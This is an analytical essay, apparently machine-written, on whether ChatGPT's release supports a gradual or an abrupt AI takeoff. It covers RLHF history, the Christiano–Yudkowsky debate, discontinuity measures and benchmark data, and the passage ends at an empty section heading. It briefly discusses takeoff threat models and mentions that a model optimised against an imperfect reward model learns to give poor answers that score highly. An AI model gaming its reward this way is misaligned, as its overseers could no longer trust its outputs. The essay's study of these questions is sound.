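# How the Continuous and Discontinuous Takeoff Camps Interpreted ChatGPT

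## The release of ChatGPT and the argument about takeoff that preceded it

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. The chatbot replies to typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Public opinion of AI changed within weeks, and according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025), no technology product had ever grown faster.

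By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers who worry about advanced AI had been arguing for well over a decade about "takeoff", the passage of AI from roughly human-level ability to something far beyond it. One side expected many small steps that people could watch as they happened, while the other expected a single jump that people could not have foreseen from earlier trends. Many on the gradual side thought ChatGPT had suddenly changed what the public believed about AI, even though the technology had improved steadily. Others took it as a warning that a small addition to an existing system can unexpectedly bring out a large ability, and some who expect an abrupt takeoff said it had no bearing on their view. Judging between these interpretations requires knowing what OpenAI had already released and what the two sides had claimed before ChatGPT came out.

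### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The sequence starts in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI sold access through an API, which let developers' programs send the model a piece of text, called a prompt, and get text back. It did not offer the public a chat window.

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. This training made it capable but gave it no particular tendency to do what users asked. Given a question, a base model continues the kind of document in which the question might appear, so it may produce an answer or four more questions. Developers got useful work out of GPT-3 by writing prompts whose likeliest continuation was the text they wanted, often by starting with a few solved examples. This took some skill. For *Training language models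 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues needed a good general-purpose preamble for GPT-3 to make a comparison fair, so two of them each spent an hour looking for one, and the team used the better result. OpenAI's documentation for *davinci-002*, a later base model, advises most customers to use a different model.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post in which OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, illustrates the problem. OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back so that everyone could see. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI,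 told the news site Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was in effect guessing at a pattern, as though the request were text on a random webpage. OpenAI chose the example, which favors the tuned model.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model answer a request instead of continuing it. In its simplest form, people pair requests with good responses, and the developer trains the model to produce similar responses. Before OpenAI used the method, two 2021 projects, FLAN and T0, tuned models on large collections of academic language tasks with written instructions attached, and several groups had found that such tuning improved performance on tasks outside the training set. OpenAI's approach differed mostly in its choice of material. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write model answers, and took most of their prompts from what customers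 had typed into an early version of the product. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering, which the academic collections emphasized. Raters preferred InstructGPT's output to that of a GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN collection 78% of the time.

In addition to demonstrations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a separate "reward model", which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer; if A scores two points higher, the rater picks A about 88% of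 the time. The team then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. They also penalised it for differing too much from the version trained on demonstrations, because a model optimised too strongly against an imperfect reward model learns to give poor answers that score highly.

The raters preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version in 85% of comparisons, but in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. A better prompt therefore closed part of the gap, which fits OpenAI's interpretation that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out. OpenAI reasoned that the tuning could not have taught the model much that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. This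 is an inference from the size of the training budget, not a measurement. If it is right, a good part of InstructGPT's usefulness had been in GPT-3 since 2020.

OpenAI had put an early version of InstructGPT on its API in January 2021, and on 27 January 2022 it made updated InstructGPT models the default there, trained on the same human feedback data by a slightly different method. Later in 2022 it released text-davinci-002, a tuned version of a newer base model trained on a mixture of text and code. The change was easy to miss because the name resembled that of text-davinci-001, which was a tuned GPT-3. OpenAI did not publicly call the newer family GPT-3.5 until later, so developers spent months using a GPT-3.5 model without knowing it. Reporting on ChatGPT in the week after its release, AIwire (2022) remarked that OpenAI had not previously announced the update.

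On 28 November 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003. According to an account quoted in VentureBeat (2022), it was trained with RLHF, whereas text-davinci-002 had been trained on human demonstrations and highly scored samples of the model's own output. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later. OpenAI (2022) described it as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, tuned from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. The company used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. The main difference was that human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data recast as conversation.

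ChatGPT behaved differently from InstructGPT. In one example chosen by OpenAI, the two models were asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and said he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT first pointed out that he died in 1506 and then treated the rest as pretend. ChatGPT was also free during what OpenAI called a research preview, and using it required no programming. GPT-4, a more capable model, came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

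### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

The takeoff argument goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated it on a blog. Scott Alexander recounts the history in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions accumulating over decades or centuries and no single moment of takeoff. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson's view relied on the idea that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains, which came to look less likely as machine learning advanced. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, took over the gradual side of the argument and wrote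 the standard case for it. He also helped make ChatGPT possible, as lead author of the 2017 paper from which RLHF for language models descends and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a slow, continuous takeoff, using "takeoff" mainly in an economic sense, for the period in which AI speeds up growth. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since worse versions of things are easier to make, and that the slightly worse one would have nearly as large an effect on the world. He concluded that the world will already be changing fast, and visibly, by the time the most powerful systems arrive. To make the claim testable, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles within any single year. At present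 a doubling takes about 25 years. To the objection that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass everything else, he replied that an AI that improves itself only moderately well should come first, and will already have sped things up by the time a much better one exists. He thought the historical record supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to the essay section by section in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted the first premise, writing that whatever happens, someone will be able to look back over the development history and find earlier systems that pointed to the final one. He rejected the second premise, because a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its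 transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little innovation over earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small change in the multiplication factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies away into one that grows. He also doubted that the intermediate stages would show up in economic statistics, because regulation and institutional inertia hold back the use of a merely good AI but would not hold back one able to ignore them.

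Much of the disagreement is about chimpanzees. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet, and Yudkowsky took this as proof that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those areas remained available until evolution found them by chance. AI developers, he argued, do aim at usefulness and will make such gains as they come within reach. Alexander compares the chimpanzee case to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales explode overnight, but only because management had overlooked something obvious. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had explained away the one clear example and then gone back to assuming smooth progress.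 Alexander concluded that the analogy should not carry much weight, which seems fair, but Christiano's assumption that companies seeking profit do not leave large, easy improvements unmade for long is relevant to ChatGPT.

The speed of takeoff greatly affects how people can prepare for it. If takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming, and they can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and win governments' support. If it is abrupt, the prevailing view may still be that transformative AI is decades away just before it arrives, and safety work has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error.

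### Gradual does not mean slow

The usual labels for the two sides, "slow" and "fast", have caused a lot of confusion because they describe how steep the curve of AI progress is, not whether it has breaks. A curve without breaks can still be very steep. Scott Alexander illustrates this on Astral Codex Ten with Mount Everest, whose face is steep but continuous, in that no point is much higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

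He was writing about Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which came out in January 2023, some weeks after ChatGPT. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled takeoff as continuous and still estimated about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a further year. These estimates concern ability, and actual adoption might lag. Takeoff is fast in his model because AI contributes more and more to AI research. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the hardware that trains the first AI able to replace a researcher could then run something like 100 million copies. Davidson belongs to the gradual camp, and he thanks both Christiano and Yudkowsky for feedback in the report's acknowledgements.

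The word "slow" is also misleading because AI has a larger effect sooner in a slow takeoff. Christiano pointed out that the weaker systems that come before superintelligence would already be transforming the economy. Yudkowsky thought this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later. Christiano was measuring from the arrival of superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky was measuring from 2021.

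Smooth progress can also look like a jump to anyone who sees only its effects. Alexander, explaining Yudkowsky's view, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate, all of society changes.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 raises a milder version of the same difficulty. The reaction was sudden, but much of the technology was not new. The base model had finished training early in the year, instruction-tuned models had been the default on OpenAI's API for ten months, and text-davinci-002, a tuned model from the same GPT-3.5 family, had been on sale for part of that time. The new elements were the training on dialogue, the free public page, and the use of RLHF on a GPT-3.5 model, which had reached customers only two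 days earlier in text-davinci-003. The questions are how additions that look so modest changed people's beliefs about AI so much, and whether they also greatly changed what AI could do.

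## What counts as a discontinuity, and where ChatGPT was one

When people argue over whether ChatGPT was a jump, some mean a jump in the quality of the model, some in the number of users, and some in attention to AI. The most careful definition of a jump comes from AI Impacts, a research group that spent several years collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress to judge how likely it is in AI. Its method gives very different answers for ChatGPT depending on the measure.

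### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolating the earlier trend. The group expresses its size in years. One takes the last known value of some measure, works out how many years the old rate of improvement would have needed to reach the new value, and subtracts the years that actually went by. If the measure moves from *s*₁ at time *t*₁ to *s*₂ at time *t*₂, and had been improving at a rate *r* per year, the discontinuity is

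(*s*₂ − *s*₁)/*r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

In AI Impacts' example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and an invention has now taken it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity "moderate" if it is worth between 10 and 100 years, "large" if it is worth 100 or more, and "substantial" in either case. It adds "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point really departs from it, since a big number means little if the earlier data were sparse or erratic.

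AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* contains further rules that matter for ChatGPT. The data should record the best result known at each date, and a point needs at least two earlier ones before anyone can say whether it broke the trend. A long stall followed by a catch-up does not count as a discontinuity. If nothing improves for a hundred years and then all the progress expected in that time arrives at once, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero.

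AI Impacts examined 38 trends, mostly ones in which somebody already suspected a jump, and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, the famous case, jumped ahead by about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit of weight. Because of how it chose the trends, AI Impacts treats its rates as something like upper bounds for technology in general. Substantial jumps occurred in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six that tracked how well a product did its job.

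AI has had few such jumps. AlexNet, a neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest by a wide margin, led much of the field to take up neural networks, but it was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the contest's previous two years of results. Chess program ratings never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

Ten years is a very high bar for AI. On one estimate from the 2010s, the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. Multiplying it ten-thousandfold overnight would have put someone less than four years ahead of that trend, which would not have counted as even a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' classification. A takeoff that alarmed everybody could therefore be classed as smooth, so for AI it seems better to report how many years ahead of trend a development was than to use the labels.

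### Jumps, bends and thresholds

A jump moves the curve to a new level. Progress can also surprise people when the curve steepens from roughly the level they expected. Sometimes both happen at once. The airspeed record set by the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, in 1956 was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16.

AI progress has clearly sped up since ChatGPT. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index rose by about 8.3 points a year up to April 2024 and by about 15.5 afterwards. The timing is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the change is March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which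 work through a problem at length before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning.

This analysis could not have found a jump, because Epoch required the two lines to meet at the break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to earlier ones. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line fitted best. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

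The jump was small by AI Impacts' standard. In a later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, the trend line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 about 4.7 points above the line for other models. The older line was rising about 6 points a year, so reasoning models began about nine months ahead. Their line rises 14 points a year, and within a few years this faster growth adds many times more than the initial jump.

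A technology can cross a threshold without any change in its progress curve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a boat that improves steadily until one day it can reach the next island. The ratings of chess programs also rose without a large break, yet at some point in those years the best program went from losing to the world champion to beating him. Anyone who watched only the matches against the champion would have seen no progress for decades and then a sudden change.

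AI Impacts doubts that thresholds often cause jumps in things people value. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the spending would offset much of the gain. The argument assumes that somebody noticed the threshold and aimed for it, and Christiano assumes the same of profit-seeking companies. That assumption may not have held for chatbots in 2022, when OpenAI itself offered ChatGPT as a research preview.

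### ChatGPT's step in test scores

A calculation for ChatGPT needs a test that researchers have given to every model in the series. The best candidate is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics and law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) reported that the largest GPT-3 model beat chance by almost 20 percentage points. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% and GPT-3 scored about 44%.

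For the later models, *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) compiled scores from other papers and filled some of the gaps with its own tests. The scores are 60.0% for text-davinci-002, 64.6% for text-davinci-003, 67.3% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 86.4% for GPT-4. OpenAI sold gpt-3.5-turbo to developers from early March 2023 as the model behind ChatGPT, and it has to stand in for the November version. Dating it to 30 November credits ChatGPT with any improvement OpenAI made over the winter, which makes a jump more likely to appear. Text-davinci-002 is dated below to 15 March 2022, the date Epoch AI gives for GPT-3.5.

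| Model | Date | MMLU score | Distance from the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | about 44% | no earlier points |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | 60.0% | only one earlier point |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | 64.6% | 2 months behind |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 30 November 2022 | 67.3% | 4 months ahead |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 86.4% | 21 months ahead |

In the ChatGPT row, the discontinuity is about four months. Between GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, OpenAI's models gained 20.6 points in two and a half years, or 8.2 points a year. ChatGPT added 2.7 points, which is 0.33 of a year's progress at that rate. It came out only two days after text-davinci-003, so almost all of that gain was ahead of the trend.

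Other reasonable choices change the figure but don't change the conclusion much. Hardly anyone had used text-davinci-003 before ChatGPT appeared, so one might compare ChatGPT with text-davinci-002 instead. The gain is then 7.3 points, but over eight and a half months, which puts ChatGPT only about six weeks ahead of the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-3.5 a score of 70.0%, higher than Fu and colleagues measured. With that score, ChatGPT is eight months ahead when compared with text-davinci-003 and five months ahead when compared with text-davinci-002. But the two sources used different prompts, and their scores for much the same model differ by 2.7 points, as much as the scores for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT differ in the table. ChatGPT was somewhere between zero and eight months ahead of the trend.

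GPT-4 was a much bigger step. It came out 104 days after ChatGPT and gained 19 points, about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Even if GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, GPT-4 was about 16 months ahead of the trend. If there was a break in OpenAI's exam scores, it came with GPT-4 in March 2023.

MMLU could not have shown a ten-year jump, because its scale stops at 100%. Even a model with a perfect score in November 2022 would have been only 4.3 years ahead of text-davinci-003. Percentages also understate progress near the top, where the remaining questions tend to be the hardest. Log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, have no ceiling and are one way to correct for this. On that scale, ChatGPT's step is still about four months, while GPT-4's lead grows to about 2.6 years.

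The trend so far includes only OpenAI's models. AI Impacts records the best result that anyone had at each date, and by that rule ChatGPT drops out of the series, because the state of the art in November 2022 was already ahead of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports 67.6% for Chinchilla, which the AI company DeepMind described in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. By October Google had Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model that scored 70.9% in the table that Fu and colleagues compiled and 75.2% according to OpenAI's report. Chinchilla was never publicly released, and outsiders could not use PaLM, the model on which Google built Flan-PaLM.

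Language models had already surprised specialists before ChatGPT's release. In 2021, a group of forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark 15 months early. This gave people who followed these scores a reason to revise their expectations in the spring of 2022, but it doesn't show that progress broke from its trend, because the forecasters may have extrapolated too cautiously.

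Epoch's index gives a similar result by a different method. It dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and scores it at 118.6, compared with 110.0 for the best earlier model in the data, from late January. At 8.3 points a year, that gain is about eleven months of progress beyond the time that passed. GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher a year later, slightly less than a year's gain at that rate. The index therefore has its largest break of the period eight months before ChatGPT and none at ChatGPT itself. A version of gpt-3.5-turbo from November 2023 even scores slightly lower than the March 2022 entry. The early scores are uncertain, though. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, which includes the January model's score, and Epoch advises caution with anything before 2023.

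Epoch's page also lists results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A GPT-3 base model manages tasks of about 9 seconds, a GPT-3.5 model from September 2023 manages 36 seconds, and GPT-4 manages more than 5 minutes. On this measure too, the big jump in the OpenAI series came with GPT-4.

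### What a smooth score can hide

The obvious objection to all this is that exam scores may be the wrong thing to measure. The same dispute arose over GPT-3, and there it concerned perplexity, the usual score for predicting text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word of a text that is *N* words long, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as picking one out of 20 equally likely words. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange, a reader who had looked at the benchmark data wrote that GPT-3 did not seem to be a discontinuity in perplexity, but might be one in some way that is harder to measure. Other readers thought perplexity was a poor guide to discontinuities in language models. A model may suddenly become able to translate, do arithmetic or write a usable program with little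 change in its perplexity, which is an average over all words.

ChatGPT gives this objection more force than GPT-3 did, because exam scores leave out most of what instruction tuning adds. Researchers usually show the model several solved questions before the one they score, as developers did to get answers out of GPT-3. Fu and colleagues chose this format because they thought a test without examples suits tuned models better and may underestimate base models. The format is sensible for comparing what models can do when an expert prompts them, but it removes the difference that an ordinary user would notice first.

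According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on a base model called code-davinci-002. On MMLU, the base model scored 64.5%, text-davinci-002 scored 60.0%, and text-davinci-003 scored 64.6%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the base model scored higher than all three. Judged by these tests alone, the year of tuning that turned an awkward text predictor into a product for millions of people brought almost no improvement.

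The steps rank quite differently by human preference than by exam scores. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a carefully prompted GPT-3 in 71% of comparisons. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of 5,214 user-submitted prompts. The raters and prompts differed between the two studies, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, raters favored the tuned model over GPT-3 at least as much as they favored GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, even though tuning did little for exam scores and the step to GPT-4 raised MMLU by 16 points or more.

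The reply is that a coarse measure can show a jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. If a problem requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 35%, at 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Someone who counts only finished answers sees success rise from 11% to 90%, although accuracy per step rose only from 80% to 99%. An online essay, *General capability*, extends the objection to every measure in use, arguing that a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, and that the intervals on Epoch's index depend on modelling assumptions, much as those of IQ do.

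Both sides have a point, and I don't think either measure is the real one. The coarse measure captures finished answers, which users care about, but it cannot show whether the technology changed course. AI Impacts argues that if a new trait really mattered, some broader measure that people were already tracking should jump as well, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. ChatGPT fails this test on exam scores and passes it, if at all, on usefulness to people who cannot write a good prompt. But most of the improvement in following instructions that OpenAI measured came with InstructGPT, which customers could use in an early version from January 2021. ChatGPT added conversation and open public access in November 2022.

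### Users, attention and money

The user numbers are the best-known evidence for a jump. Hypergrid Business (2023), a trade news site, reported that ChatGPT had one million users within five days. It also reported an outside estimate, by analysts at the bank UBS, that 100 million people were using ChatGPT by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Growing from one million to 100 million by the end of January meant doubling about every nine days.

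AI Impacts' formula needs an earlier trend, and ChatGPT as a product had none. Its user count rose from zero on its first day, which the formula would treat as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every new product has one. For example, when a company launches an operating system update, the number of people using that version shoots up, but the number using operating systems does not. Whether ChatGPT was a discontinuity therefore depends on which earlier products it is compared with. OpenAI's earlier language models were offered as a service for developers, and a free public page will attract far more users than that whatever the quality of the model. Among consumer applications in general, ChatGPT set a record, but new records are normal there because more people are online and software spreads more easily than it used to.

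The unit of measurement matters as much as the choice of products to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record time for an application to reach 100 million users was 25 months, fell to 10 months five years later, and fell to two months with ChatGPT after another five years. Measured in months, the record had been falling by three months a year, so ChatGPT's eight-month improvement equals less than three years of progress at that rate and arrived more than two years late. Measured in users gained per month, the record rose from 4 million to 10 million to 50 million. A straight line through the first two values puts ChatGPT 28 years ahead of trend, a moderate discontinuity. An exponential curve through the same two values, the shape AI Impacts leans towards in doubtful cases, puts it just under four years ahead, a small jump.

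The total number of people who knowingly use any language model is probably the fairest series to judge by, and the jump in it looks real. AI Impacts points out that software usually spreads gradually because it replaces something slightly worse, such as an older audio player, but most of ChatGPT's users were not replacing an older chatbot. In February 2023 a survey by Fishbowl, a social network for professionals, found that 43% of its respondents used ChatGPT or similar tools at work, up from 27% a month earlier. Fishbowl's respondents are not typical workers, and two data points can't establish a trend, but a rise of 16 points in a month is hard to explain as the continuation of a slow earlier climb.

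Public attention is harder to measure in years because it has no agreed unit. Searches for the word "ChatGPT" started from zero, as did its user count, so a fair measure would need a broader series, such as news coverage of AI as a whole. Still, developers had been using a GPT-3.5 model for months, but public opinion changed only when OpenAI put one in a chat window, because most people had never had a chance to try it.

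Spending could hardly have jumped at the same moment, because ChatGPT was free. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in March 2023, it charged a tenth of the price of its earlier models. Investment did surge afterwards, but companies commit money to chips and data centers over years, so the surge shows up as a steeper slope. AI Impacts' argument about guns implies something similar: people put effort into pursuing a large gain until they have used up much of it, so measures of value should move more smoothly than technical ones. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical. Its best support is nuclear weapons, which put explosive power per weight thousands of years ahead of its trend but made no clear difference to the cost-effectiveness of explosives. One of the readers who discussed GPT-3 in 2021 did suggest an earlier commercial break, asking whether any company before OpenAI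 had sold text completion by the token, the small unit of text that language models process.

On the available evidence, ChatGPT was a jump in how many people used a language model, and almost certainly in how much attention AI received. It was at most a few months' jump in exam scores, and no jump compared with the best models of the time. There was a large jump in raters' preferences, but most of it came with InstructGPT. Spending accelerated later.

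## The gradualist reading: people's beliefs jumped, the models did not

People who expect a gradual takeoff have a simple explanation for a jump in users without a comparable jump in exam scores: ChatGPT made the public catch up, in one go, with progress that had been going on for years. The argument depends on four claims:

1. The ability that impressed people existed before ChatGPT and had grown steadily.
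2. Most people had never seen it, so they thought AI could do much less than it could.
3. A free chat page showed it to everyone at once.
4. Something else would soon have shown it to them anyway.

It is fairly easy to show that the ability already existed and that the public had not seen it. People disagree much more about whether the chat page deserves the credit for revealing it, and whether the public would soon have found out anyway.

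### What had been on sale for ten months

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for continuity twice in early 2023. In an interview that winter, he said OpenAI had offered the model for ChatGPT on its API for about ten months before making ChatGPT, and that he had expected another company to turn it into a chatbot. In March, the week GPT-4 was released, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him which GPT model people would look back on as the leap. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he answered that he thought of progress as a "continual exponential" and would find it very hard to name a single moment when AI went from not happening to happening. If he had to pick one, he said, it would be ChatGPT, because of its usability, meaning both RLHF and the interface, rather than its underlying model.

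Ten months before ChatGPT, though, developers were getting InstructGPT, a tuned GPT-3. They got the first GPT-3.5 model some weeks later, and OpenAI had not sold the version with dialogue training before it released ChatGPT. Altman's claim is therefore true of close relatives of ChatGPT but not quite of ChatGPT itself, so the last steps of training may have mattered.

The people who built ChatGPT also described it as mostly old technology. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between the models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" and that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. He also said OpenAI had made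 it more aligned with what people want, and called that amazing progress. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the conversational training data turned out to have a big positive effect.

These people were describing their own product, and Altman had a reason to favor continuity. In the same conversation with Fridman, he defended OpenAI's habit of releasing imperfect systems early, partly because it gives people time to get used to the technology. That defense works best if each release is a small step. Apart from the exam scores, there is some outside support for what he said. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had trained a very similar conversational assistant well before ChatGPT and kept it for research, so at least two companies had the ability before the public knew about it. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023)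 gave general readers much the same account in February, describing an overnight sensation with decades of research behind it.

### Why people had not noticed

Few people outside the industry had any reason to try OpenAI's earlier models. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in March 2025 by the business newsletter Stratechery, Altman recalled that the GPT-3 API had been doing fine but not great, and that copywriting was the only field in which customers had built real businesses on it. OpenAI did notice developers chatting with the model on its test page, the Playground, just because they found it interesting. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter, said that he and two colleagues had started an AI interview series in October 2022 because nobody knew about AI and people needed to build products.

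OpenAI's own staff made the opposite mistake. They knew what the model could do but did not foresee the reaction. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that people who work on the models so much forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a fuller explanation in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said his "prediction error" was failing to expect that people would love GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and Brockman said that once staff have a new model, they see only the old one's flaws. OpenAI paid about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release. There were some signs that people wanted it, he said, but only someone close to the details would have noticed them.

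OpenAI's staff knew the models well and still did not foresee the reaction, which complicates the idea that people were surprised only because they were behind on the facts. One possible reply is that the staff were wrong about the public and not about the model, because they had forgotten how little everybody else had seen. Agarwal's and Brockman's remarks fit that reply, since both describe people who had got used to something that was new to the rest of the world. Even so, knowing where the models stood on the trend did not help OpenAI predict what would happen when it released one.

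### Christiano's perception gap

Paul Christiano gave the clearest version of the gradualist explanation in late January 2023, about two months after the launch. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defended his work against critics who thought that RLHF had hastened dangerous AI by making language models more profitable. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" yet, because training on examples of good answers works nearly as well, and that holding RLHF back would only have left people underestimating AI for longer.

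A reader objected that this was a strange thing to write just after ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought the RLHF in text-davinci-003 had made only a modest improvement on the simpler tuning in text-davinci-002. He listed what he considered the more important differences between ChatGPT and what came before:

- OpenAI trained it to talk directly with the end user as an assistant, whereas the earlier models were for developers.
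- OpenAI released it in a way that made it much easier for more people to use.
- People had not appreciated the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, and ChatGPT went viral because it combined the assistant training with the easy access.
- If there were also large differences in capability, he expected them to come mostly from improvements that had nothing to do with RLHF.

He attributed ChatGPT's impact to "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of [language model] abilities and reality." He wrote that this mismatch was going to disappear sooner or later, and that the release of GPT-4 probably would have removed it if ChatGPT had not. He was not defending ChatGPT's release, and accepted that one could reasonably think it was a really destructive decision.

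On this view, the size of the reaction depends on how much progress people had missed, and has little to do with how much the latest model added. Two and a half years of unnoticed improvement would produce a big surprise whenever people finally looked. But Christiano's list does include a change in the model, its training as an assistant, so he was not claiming that any language model behind a free chat page would have caused the same reaction. He did think the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good dialogue, without the reinforcement learning.

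### The case for RLHF as the decisive ingredient

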